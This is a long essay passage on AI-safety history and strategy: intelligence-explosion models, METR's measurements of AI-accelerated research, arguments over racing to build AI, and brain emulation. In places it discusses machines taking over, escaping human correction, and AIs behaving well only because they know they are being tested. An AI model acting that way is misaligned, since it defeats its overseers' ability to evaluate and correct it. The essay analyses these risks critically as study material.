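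In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky tried to turn this disagreement into a research programme. He identified the central question as how much more capable a machine becomes when it uses its present ability to improve itself, which he called the "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

Yudkowsky illustrated the stakes with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reactor's output doubled every two minutes. It rose this slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced 1.0006 new ones each, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could plan for this because he understood uranium. Someone who just piled up bricks and watched the instruments might have discovered the danger too late.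 Yudkowsky thought that AI researchers understood AI too poorly to plan as Fermi did.

He then set out three positions:

- **Fizzle:** returns fall so quickly that reinvestment soon achieves almost nothing. Suppose that the gain from *w* units of work is the natural logarithm of *w*. Then 1,000 units give a gain of 6.908, and reinvesting that gain raises it only to 6.915.
- **Combustion:** machines join a world economy that already reinvests its gains, and growth rises gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
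- **Explosion:** one system reinvests its gains on short timescales, without waiting for new chip factories, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing access to more hardware.

Yudkowsky wanted supporters of each position to write down their return curves and state which historical observations would refute them. Possible observations included the evolution of the brain, the progress of chess programs, and Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He doubted that anyone could find out when an intelligence explosion would happen, but thought it might be possible to work out its general shape. The proposal was good, but all the evidence available in 2013 came from processes other than AI improving AI.

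### The case against sustained acceleration

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argued that advocates of the hypothesis had still not justified their growth assumptions. He granted for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and questioned only what happens next. The assumptions are strong. In a 2014 model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad pointed out that fast growth often levels off. A well-known 1960 model, fitted to a period of accelerating population growth, projected that the human population would become infinite by 2026.

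Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because increased spending and staff made up for an eighteenfold fall in research productivity. Thorstad holds that the difficulty lies in the problems rather than the researchers, so machine researchers would face it too.

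Bottlenecks are another reason to doubt a sudden rise. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the last tenth cannot speed up, the whole runs at most ten times faster. Hardware also needs mines, factories and energy, and transistors are approaching the size of atoms. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

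The philosopher David Chalmers had defended the opposite assumption, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was Alan Turing, who designed a computer when the average person could have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad seems right in his reply that one case from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, doesn't show how returns behave after many rounds of improvement.

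The strongest reply to Thorstad accepts that ideas get harder to find. Suppose that research effort *E* and the present level of intelligence together determine progress:

dI/dt = c · E^λ · I^(1 − β)

The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. While humans do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once machines do it, *E* may grow in proportion to *I*. Substituting *I* for *E* gives the original model with *r* = 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Diminishing returns therefore rule out an explosion only if they are steep enough to outweigh the growth in the number and quality of researchers. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include falling research productivity.

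Thorstad's argument from linear gains also depends on the scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The case for preparing early also does not require growth to continue for many orders of magnitude, because a few quick doublings beyond human ability might be enough to leave people unable to correct a machine. Thorstad's criticism still holds against anyone who treats a sustained explosion as the default, but it is weaker against someone who assigns a shorter burst a probability of, say, 10 per cent.

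### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Early measurements of AI's contribution to AI research favoured the sceptics. The *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a randomised trial of software developers using the AI tools of early 2025. Developers took 19 per cent longer on their tasks when they could use the tools, though they believed the tools had made them faster. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), newer models were speeding developers up.

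METR's staff then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest anyone has come to the measurement Yudkowsky asked for. Lorica (2026) summarises its findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

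The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure.

If the estimate is roughly right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than two times, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so for it to improve twice as fast through software alone, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and progress depends on the square root of each,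 labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster progress has also used up easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, but the 2025 trial is a good reason to be careful with self-reports.

A competing explanation is that Anthropic benefited later than OpenAI from reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on an index of many benchmarks began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time companies introduced these models. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page updated since then, points out that OpenAI's models caused that break and that Anthropic's own break came in late 2025. Each company doubled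 its pace once. A one-off gain would make the index rise in a steeper straight line, whereas a feedback loop with *r* above 1 should make it keep curving upwards. About a year of data, with wide margins of error, is not enough to tell which is happening.

The findings do weaken the bottleneck argument. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reasons that if extra labour from AI has already doubled the pace, a shortage of computing power for experiments cannot be as strict a limit as some economists believed, though it could still become one later. The findings made Davidson much more confident that AI research will be automated early, but only moderately more confident that an explosion will follow. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) go further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI systems good enough to replace its entire human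 research staff, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are more doubtful about AI's ability to do research. They argue that AI has improved rapidly on tasks with checkable answers, and that the gap between these and open-ended tasks is widening. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. This result is compatible with METR's findings, because much of METR's published evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Kapoor and his co-authors also expect human and organisational change to set the pace at which AI transforms society. That is plausible for hospitals and courts, but a burst of progress inside an AI company needs the cooperation of few outside institutions, so slow change elsewhere offers less protection against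 it.

So far the rise has been fast but not very local. OpenAI and then Anthropic took the lead, which fits Hanson's picture of competitors who catch up with each other. But companies may be leaking less information than they did. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Hardware may also be less of a barrier than it was. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations in training, although a reply on the same page notes that its largest models may have used more. If much of the progress can come from software, a company could pull ahead without building new data centres, and governments would find it harder to detect this by counting chips.

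### Which early priorities survive a slow rise?

The case for studying the mathematics of machines that rewrite themselves weakens most if machine intelligence rises slowly. The Singularity Institute considered this work urgent because it expected a single seed AI to determine the future. If many developers release many imperfect systems over decades, an error in one of them need not be permanent.

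If machine intelligence rises gradually, research on what machines should value is still needed, but it doesn't have to specify human values completely before the first machine runs. People could still lose control, without any single machine seizing it, if companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to systems with slightly wrong goals. Relying on law and property, as Hanson does, is an alternative only while humans have enough economic or political power to keep the law working for them.

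Forecasting and risk analysis remain relevant however quickly machine intelligence rises, and companies have now taken up part of this work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies agree on limits and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but noted that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss alone could therefore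 miss a speed-up like the one in 2024.

Training researchers and improving institutions benefit most from a slow rise, which gives both time to have an effect. A fast but widespread rise also makes them the most urgent priorities. Anthropic's rules set a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the early-warning level, although it agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from them was low. If the pace of research keeps doubling, a review that takes four months will describe systems the company has already replaced, so the people, the measurements and the authority to act on them have to be in place before the acceleration starts.

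## Should the machine be built quickly or only after its safety is worked out?

If people have to be ready before machine intelligence accelerates, building the machine slowly seems the obvious choice. Good and Yudkowsky both initially favoured building it quickly because they thought humanity might destroy itself without a superintelligent machine, but both later changed their minds.

### Good's case for early construction

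After his opening claim about human survival, Good set a research priority of understanding more about the brain, or thought, or both, because people would need that understanding to design an ultraintelligent machine. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat explains the claim through Good's life. During the Second World War Good broke German codes at Bletchley Park, where he helped to build and program one of the first electronic computers. He wrote the paper a few years after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In Barrat's reading, Good thought that only better thinking could save people from the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, and that this thinking would have to come from machines.

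Good (1962) predicted that the machines would cause overpopulation, because they would eliminate disease, and unemployment, because they would design efficient robots. He thought they would need to give political and economic advice to make up for these problems. He also hoped that there would eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, since several might come into conflict.

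In a 1998 biographical note for a computing award, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" in his opening claim should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

### The race against nanotechnology

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) based a schedule on a similar fear. He was worried about molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of tiny machines to build things atom by atom. He thought civilisation could not stay as it was for long, because people would either destroy themselves or create better minds. He argued that nanotechnological weapons, unlike nuclear ones, have no built-in limitations that discourage their use. He expected powerful organisations to develop them at top speed and use them for blackmail or attack, though he admitted he could not picture the stages in detail.

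*Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes his early estimate that humanity had at most a 30 per cent chance of survival. He said this was why he was not picky about which kind of singularity he would accept.

Yudkowsky then estimated when each technology would arrive if research continued at its existing pace and none of the others came first to help it:

| Technology | Estimated date |
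|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier |
| Adults altered to think more rationally | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands that link a brain to a computer | 2020 |
| People enhanced as children begin to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading of human minds into computers | 2040 |

Yudkowsky thought AI would have to be sped up by about ten years to arrive before nanotechnology, and uploading by about thirty, which he considered basically impossible. He thought AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to speed up, so he set 2010 as the target, with 2005 preferable.

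The first entry for human enhancement is dated five years before AI, so the dates alone do not favour AI, but cost made a difference. Yudkowsky guessed that AI work could start with about $100,000 and that $300,000 would keep it going for three years. A comment under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quotes him in December 2002 asking for at least $100 million a year to begin on human enhancement, along with some way to resolve the legal problems with the American drug regulator. More powerful enhancement would also need devices that work inside the brain, and he expected nanotechnological weapons to come first because they only have to work in the open air. But the smaller sum would have paid for only two programmers, and he did not think they were likely to bring about the singularity.

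Yudkowsky therefore wanted a whole industry to share the work. Volunteers would develop a common AI architecture as open-source software, as they had developed the Linux operating system. It would first help programmers write and debug code. Companies would adopt it to cut their software costs, and the profits would pay for better versions. Because the AI specialised in source code, each improvement would also bring it closer to rewriting itself. Finally, a dedicated team would run a seed AI on rented supercomputers. He wanted the project to be ready to evade regulation, by moving to Australia or China if necessary. AI tools now speed up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic, but they came from neural networks trained on large amounts of text, not from the hand-designed modules he had planned.

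### What the calculation left out

Yudkowsky justified the plan by expected value. In his example, one action leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30 per cent and to the singularity with a probability of 50 per cent. Another gives 20 and 45 per cent. If the singularity is worth 1 and the war −*L*, the second action is better when:

0.45 − 0.2*L* > 0.5 − 0.3*L*

This holds when *L* is greater than 0.5, so anyone who thinks the war is more than half as bad as the singularity is good should accept a slightly smaller chance of the singularity in return for less risk of war. Yudkowsky said he never did the arithmetic himself, because estimates accurate to within a factor of ten were enough to give clear advice.

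His example has no separate entry for a singularity that goes wrong, and adding one can reverse the advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing raises the chance that AI arrives before a war from 40 to 70 per cent, and that a rushed AI is safe 30 per cent of the time and a careful one 90 per cent. People then survive in 21 per cent of cases if they race and 36 per cent if they do not. Racing would be better only if the rushed AI were safe more than about 51 per cent of the time.

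The deadline also turned out to be wrong. By December 2026 nobody had built the weapons Yudkowsky feared, while AI had advanced considerably. The danger may still have been worth taking seriously in 2000, but developers who rushed to finish a superintelligence by 2010 would have taken a large risk to avoid a war that never happened.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

The first revision made the plan faster. After founding the Singularity Institute in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note that the AI industry might be unnecessary and that the Institute did not plan to use open-source development. He believed he now understood seed AI better, and that a private team might build one in three stages with fewer resources. He kept the original plan as a fallback.

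Yudkowsky later concluded that the nanotechnology argument had not been his real reason for haste. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he recalled growing up on books that defended technology against people who wanted to regulate it. He first noticed that human survival was at risk in about 1997 or 1998, during an online argument over whether defence against nanotechnology would be easy. He already planned to build AI at full speed, and he kept the plan but gave it a new justification. The argument could still be sound, but his earlier belief in its conclusion is a reason to check its premises more carefully, including its dates, which were guesses.

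Yudkowsky took longer to see that the AI itself could be the danger. He had assumed a superintelligence would be moral and too smart to be corrupted. According to a summary of his 2008 post *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he first considered Friendly AI as a contingency plan, which let him reconsider his views on ethics gradually. In 2001 he published a long design for a benevolent AI. But the Singularity Institute still meant to build the machine itself, according to its announcement at about the same time in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. It had also begun to urge other projects to adopt Friendly AI.

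*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates the break to late 2002, while *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, by Yudkowsky and Ruby, puts the last step in 2003. Yudkowsky looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and concluded that they would have killed everyone if someone had carried them out. He had previously given careful reasons for going ahead without full knowledge, but he now saw that good reasons for taking a risk do not make it smaller. He decided not to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe.

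He had not turned against technology in general. In 2008 he still cited figures suggesting that slow drug approval in the United States causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 casualties a year and prevents 5,000. People can withdraw a bad drug, but he expected people to get only one attempt at superintelligence.

The obvious drawback of Yudkowsky's new rule was that somebody less careful might build the machine first. He thought that AI developers who raised this objection found losing to a rival a much more real prospect than killing everyone themselves. He no longer judged a project by comparison with its competitors, because even the best one could be fatal. His point about these developers explains why people underrate their own mistakes, but it doesn't settle how a careful developer should respond to a careless rival.

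In a comment on the post, Shane Legg wrote that he thought researchers who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a project that waited for a solution would probably not be the first to build one. Another commenter replied that outpacing rivals is useful only if one's own machine would produce a better outcome. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, while the Institute moved away from building AI.

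### A programme for learning by building

While Yudkowsky was becoming more cautious, the Institute also supported people who expected to learn about safety by making AIs. In 2008 it helped Goertzel's company Novamente to fund the start of OpenCog. The Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011), reposted on a blog in April of that year, describes a programme that still shows Goertzel's influence. It has eight areas:

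| Research area | Examples of planned work |
|---|---|
| Mathematical theory of general intelligence | Define Friendly AI formally; find out when goals stay the same as a machine rewrites itself |
| Interdisciplinary theory | Create a common vocabulary for AI designs and a developmental psychology for AIs |
| Ethical issues | Formalise the collective wishes of a population; define a beneficial outcome |
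| Existing open-source projects | Improve a simulated world; adapt the constructed language Lojban for talking to AIs |
| Safe software infrastructure | Design languages and operating systems that programmers can prove correct |
| Evaluation | Develop tests of intelligence and ethics |
| AI design | Compare existing designs, then build on them |
| Cognitive technologies | Make probabilistic reasoning more efficient; write programs that model and modify themselves |

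The areas belonged to a first phase. The second would focus mainly on designing and engineering a general AI, and the programme treated ethics as part of that engineering. The first general AI would probably be more like a baby than an adult, so people would have to teach it gradually and know how its moral development depended on its intellectual development. Goertzel and a colleague had begun to adapt Jean Piaget's theory of how children develop.

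The young AIs would learn in a simulated world, AGISim, by playing tag, imitating others and copying structures made of blocks. For the ethics tests, researchers would place an AI among other agents and assess how sensitively it behaved towards them. The Singularity Institute wanted such tests to become a standard part of AI development, though it accepted that they could not guarantee safety. The tests could detect an AI that harms others through ignorance or poor judgement, but they would be much less useful against one that behaves well because it knows people are testing it.

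### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel explained his disagreement with the Institute in an October 2010 blog post. He had been the Institute's director of research, but he said OpenCog was the only research he had directed there. He wrote the post after followers of the Institute told him they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it would not kill everybody.

What he called the "Scary Idea" was that anyone who builds an advanced general AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He agreed that AI could do this in the worst case. But he had not found a clear argument that it was likely, so he assembled one himself from four claims:

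- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon lose respect for them.
- A general AI is fairly likely to improve itself very suddenly once it reaches a certain level.
- If it does, and nobody has proved its design Friendly, it will probably not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the first claim plausible, although he thought that great intelligence might bring some sense of connection with other minds. He doubted the second, because human values have survived despite changing and taking many forms. He thought a sudden takeoff was possible but very unlikely until an AI had obviously shown the intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected progress towards that level to be fairly gradual. He had no firm view on how often a takeoff starting from an AI that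 seemed friendly would end well.

He also doubted that anyone could prove a useful AI safe. A proof about software applies to a physical machine only if the proof's assumptions about physics are correct. It also needs an exact definition of safety, whereas people understand their values largely through experience and empathy. And he suspected that any general intelligence that runs on affordable hardware must be somewhat unpredictable. His own design for a self-modifying machine with stable goals, GOLEM, needed too much computing power to be practical. If he was right, waiting for a proof would mean never building a useful AI. But if a machine is unpredictable and hard to prove safe, that is also a reason not to build it.

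The IEET post proposes an alternative in four steps. Researchers would build early-stage AIs, such as artificial toddlers, game characters and robot butlers, study the AIs' ethics as well as their thinking, and use the results to develop a theory. Humanity would then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build a limited AI guardian. Goertzel worried more about people misusing early systems than about the systems themselves. He also saw a downside to delay, since an advanced AI could cure diseases and protect people from other technologies.

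In early 2012, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel asked the Institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, publish a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. He said Anna Salamon had told a class at Rutgers University that a superhuman AI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness would almost surely destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random would almost certainly be unfriendly. He objected that nobody proposed to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, raise it with care and bring it into society. By his account, she then retreated to the claim that the risk was above zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

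Muehlhauser conceded that the view was common at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to try to formalise it and then write up whatever he still believed. The Institute was therefore asking developers to stop based on an argument it had not yet made. Goertzel said that he would give up his work if someone showed him rationally that it would probably destroy humanity, but not because of someone else's intuition.

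They also disagreed about whether a very intelligent machine could keep a ridiculous goal. Muehlhauser argued that a machine that wanted to reshape every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse would have no reason to change its goal. Goertzel suspected that real minds never run on explicit goals alone, because this takes too much computation, and that a mind in contact with the world would drift away from such a goal. He admitted that he could not prove this. Even if he is right, the machine's new goal could also be bad.

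Goertzel was right that "almost certain" needed much better support than it had. But a developer should not go ahead just because disaster is not certain. If a sudden takeoff has a 30 per cent chance of happening, and half of such takeoffs from an unproven design end in disaster, then building the machine carries a 15 per cent risk of killing everyone from this cause alone. These numbers are invented, but Goertzel's objections don't rule them out, because he declined to estimate either one. For safety, he relied on the chance to learn from early systems and stop in time.

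### Should careful developers be at the front?

Good and Yudkowsky wanted to build early because of dangers other than AI. Frontier laboratories now argue for building first partly because of the danger from other developers' AI. They say that safety-minded developers should be at the front of the field. A November 2026 statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, disputes this in the case of Anthropic.

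Whether a careful company should join the race depends on how it affects everyone else. Suppose that without it the winner has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the careful company enters, has an even chance of winning and would cause a disaster only 30 per cent of the time, the overall risk falls:

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 50% = 40%

But its entry may also make everyone hurry. If its own risk rises to 45 per cent and its rivals' to 65, the total risk is 55 per cent, and it should have stayed out even though it is safer than its rivals. The argument for entering therefore holds only if the company remains safer while racing and does not speed up its rivals so much that this cancels the benefit.

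The acceleration METR found at Anthropic makes the second condition harder to meet, since competitors probably feel pressure to keep up. Yudkowsky's reply to developers who feared losing to a rival also applies here. Even in the favourable example, the careful company helps to produce a world with a 40 per cent chance of disaster, so it can argue that taking part is better than staying out, but not that it is safe.

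Another reason to build is to learn from real systems. Goertzel expected that researchers would need early AIs to study, which looks much more plausible now that companies release one model after another. This supports having some advanced AIs to study, but it gives less support to racing to build the next one, because researchers can learn a great deal from existing models while developers wait. Goertzel's plan also included a joint decision on whether to continue once researchers had the evidence. A company that stops to wait for that decision risks falling behind its competitors.

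## Should enhanced humans or brain emulations come before artificial intelligence?

Developers who wait may lose to careless rivals, but waiting could be worthwhile if the people who eventually build artificial intelligence are wiser or more intelligent than today's researchers. Some early advocates therefore wanted to improve human minds or copy them into computers first. An enhanced person already has human motives, as would an accurate copy of a person, so nobody would have to specify those motives from scratch. Yudkowsky rejected this order in 2000, partly because he expected nanotechnological weapons to arrive first.

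### Vinge's alternative to building a separate mind

Vinge thought that intelligence amplification was very likely a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than AI alone. Human brains already contain solutions to the hardest problems, so it should be easier to build on them than to work out how people function and then reproduce all of it in a machine. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He did not want researchers to neglect AI, but he wanted them to see that work on networks and interfaces could matter just as much. He suggested these projects:

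| Project | What Vinge had in mind |
|---|---|
| Joint problem-solving | Add human intuition to searches that people usually leave to computers |
| Art | Merge an artist's taste with computer graphics |
| Chess | Admit human–computer teams to some tournaments |
| Mobile interfaces | Free users from having to sit in one place |
| Symmetrical decision support | Let the user guide the program as much as the program informs the user |
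| Group work | Use local networks and new rules of order to make a team more effective than its members |
| The internet | Develop it as a combined human and machine tool |
| Neural interfaces | Begin with artificial limbs and slow links to the brain |

Vinge thought that a brain-computer link carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise only pick items from a menu. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes precisely. Adding a new channel to an adult brain would be harder still. He therefore suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains would develop with access to simulated neural structures.

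Vinge had hoped to find a clearly safer path but admitted that he had not. Enhancing individuals, he wrote, would create "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have also taught humans to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an enhanced human one. This weakens the main argument for starting with people, which is that their motives are familiar. History gives many examples of people with those motives harming others once they became much more powerful than them.

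### What happened to the chess teams

Chess was an early test of Vinge's idea. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, met Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had won 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier. The computers caught both men's tactical errors, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with computers could matter more than the player's strength.

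The advantage did not last. A human partner helps only by overruling the engine, and this improves the team's play only if the human is right more often than not when the two disagree. As engines improved, the human was rarely right in these disagreements. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days to think, nearly all games now end in draws. This is partly because perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw, so a partner who adds a little skill may not change the result. But people were clearly most useful to these teams while the engines still made mistakes that a person could recognise.

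Unlike chess, scientific research has no final score, and it leaves people more room to choose the problem. Even so, software development has begun in a similar way to chess, since AI tools started to speed developers up only as the models improved. If the comparison holds, people with AI assistants may do better than people or AI alone for some years. Safety researchers should use that period, though it would not give them a lasting lead over machines.

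### Copying a particular brain

Whole brain emulation would go further than giving a person better tools. The standard technical account is by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, which grew out of a two-day workshop at Oxford in 2007. They divide the task into three steps:

1. **Scan:** technicians preserve a brain, cut it into thin sections and image each one finely enough to show the connections between neurons.
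2. **Interpret:** software traces the cells, finds the connections, identifies the types of cell and estimates how each part behaves.
3. **Simulate:** a computer runs the resulting model, attached to a simulated body in a simulated environment.

Brain emulation is attractive mainly because its builders do not need to understand intelligence first. If they have a complete list of a brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, they can reproduce the brain without knowing why it is organised as it is. In practice, they need some understanding to decide which data matter and to test the result.

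An emulation has to reproduce the internal causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it will probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

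How difficult this is depends on how much detail the model needs. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that there is some scale below which simplified rules can replace the fine detail, just as engineers can describe a computer's logic without following every electron. If brains have no such scale, emulation is infeasible. Most of the workshop's participants expected the right level to lie somewhere in the first three rows of this table:

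| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Earliest date on a $1 million computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | Connections and the firing of each neuron | 10^18 | 2019–2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Also voltages, currents and ion channels within cells | 10^22 | 2033–2068 |
| Metabolome | Also concentrations of chemicals | 10^25 | 2044–2087 |
| Single molecules | The position and movement of every molecule | 10^43 | 2111–2201 |

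The earlier dates assume that computing power gets cheaper as fast as it had in supercomputers, and the later ones assume the slower trend in ordinary computers. Spending $1 billion instead brings the earlier dates forward by roughly 11 years and the later ones by roughly 19. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if modelling the brain's electrophysiology is detailed enough, human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century.

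These dates cover only the hardware. Emulation also requires data from scanning a brain and interpreting the scans, and progress in those areas is harder to extrapolate. Hanson, who attended the workshop, wrote in *Scientists as Parrots* that the scientists were mostly excited and optimistic, but worried about their funding when someone proposed a consensus statement on feasibility and rates of progress.

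### How emulations might make later AI safer

Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop avoided social questions. Salamon and Shulman addressed the one that mattered most to the Singularity Institute, whether brain emulations would improve the odds of a good outcome once somebody built an AI less like a human mind.

Many people around the Institute thought so. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* cites an informal poll of participants in a workshop at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the vast majority of whom believed that emulation would allow a safer start to general AI. These people had chosen to attend such a workshop, and others in the field saw emulation very differently. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a later survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller that asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Emulation was selected by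 46 per cent of participants at conferences on general AI, but by none of the respondents from the 100 most-cited AI authors.

Salamon argues that emulations might help because people already know a good deal about human psychology. Before the technology exists, people can also decide whom to copy and design institutions in which the copies have good reasons to cooperate.

Her second reason is that emulations are software, so people could run many copies at high speed to watch over later, less human-like AIs. A thousand fast emulations might keep up with a machine that a human supervisor may be far too slow to follow.

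The third concerns how emulations would do research. If they think faster while computers stay the same, they can do much more thinking per unit of computing power. For an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, a one-month experiment would take 83 subjective years. It would therefore have a strong incentive to work out a theory first instead of trying one large system after another. Salamon thought this would favour AI designs that their builders understand.

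Fast emulations could also give the leading country more time to work on safety. In a talk on her joint work with Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon noted that the United States was four years ahead of its nearest rival in building the atomic bomb. A country with the same lead in emulation, and enough hardware to run its emulations 1,000 times faster than people, would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures.

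In the same talk she said that a world of emulations would not be stable. Simulated researchers could design general AI faster than biological ones, so emulation would lead to AI unless somebody stopped research altogether. An emulation's owner could also save a copy at its most productive moment and restart it whenever its attitude changed. This would make its behaviour predictable but might amount to total control over a person. Copies of one individual might take over by economic means or by hacking. Editing the copies to make them more intelligent could quickly make them inhuman, and they would then lose the familiar motives that made emulation appealing.

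The 4,000 years also require a single group to be in the lead. If several groups have emulations, the developers of unsafe AI get faster researchers too, and everyone may be as rushed as before.

### Would brain research produce a different AI first?

Salamon was least certain whether people could make emulation arrive first. Emulation needs hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience (the study of how brain tissue processes information). She expected computational neuroscience to be the bottleneck and thought that more funding could speed it up. But all three also help people trying to build AI by borrowing parts of the brain's design. They do not need a complete or faithful copy, so they may finish earlier, and their machine would have human-like abilities but not necessarily human motives.

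The Singularity Institute held a two-day workshop on this question after its 2011 Summit. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of the workshop's report, quotes its main findings. The group put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14 per cent if AI that does not copy the brain came first, whether or not its makers tried to make it Friendly. It also thought that brain-inspired AI would probably precede full emulation. The main tiebreaker was timing, because faster brain research would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. The group's best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation, though the report acknowledged many shortcomings in how the experts' opinions had been collected.

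An example shows what the disagreement depends on. Take the group's 14 per cent for ordinary AI and suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a good outcome is 30 per cent if emulation comes first and 5 per cent if brain-inspired AI does. More brain research makes ordinary AI less likely to be first. If *x* is the share of this change that goes to emulation and the rest goes to brain-inspired AI, the research helps when:

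30*x* + 5(1 − *x*) > 14

This holds when *x* is above 0.36. So emulation could be by far the safest of the three and still be bad to fund, if most of the money ends up producing brain-inspired AI. Wei Dai, who took part in the online discussion, worried about the same kind of spillover from decision theory.

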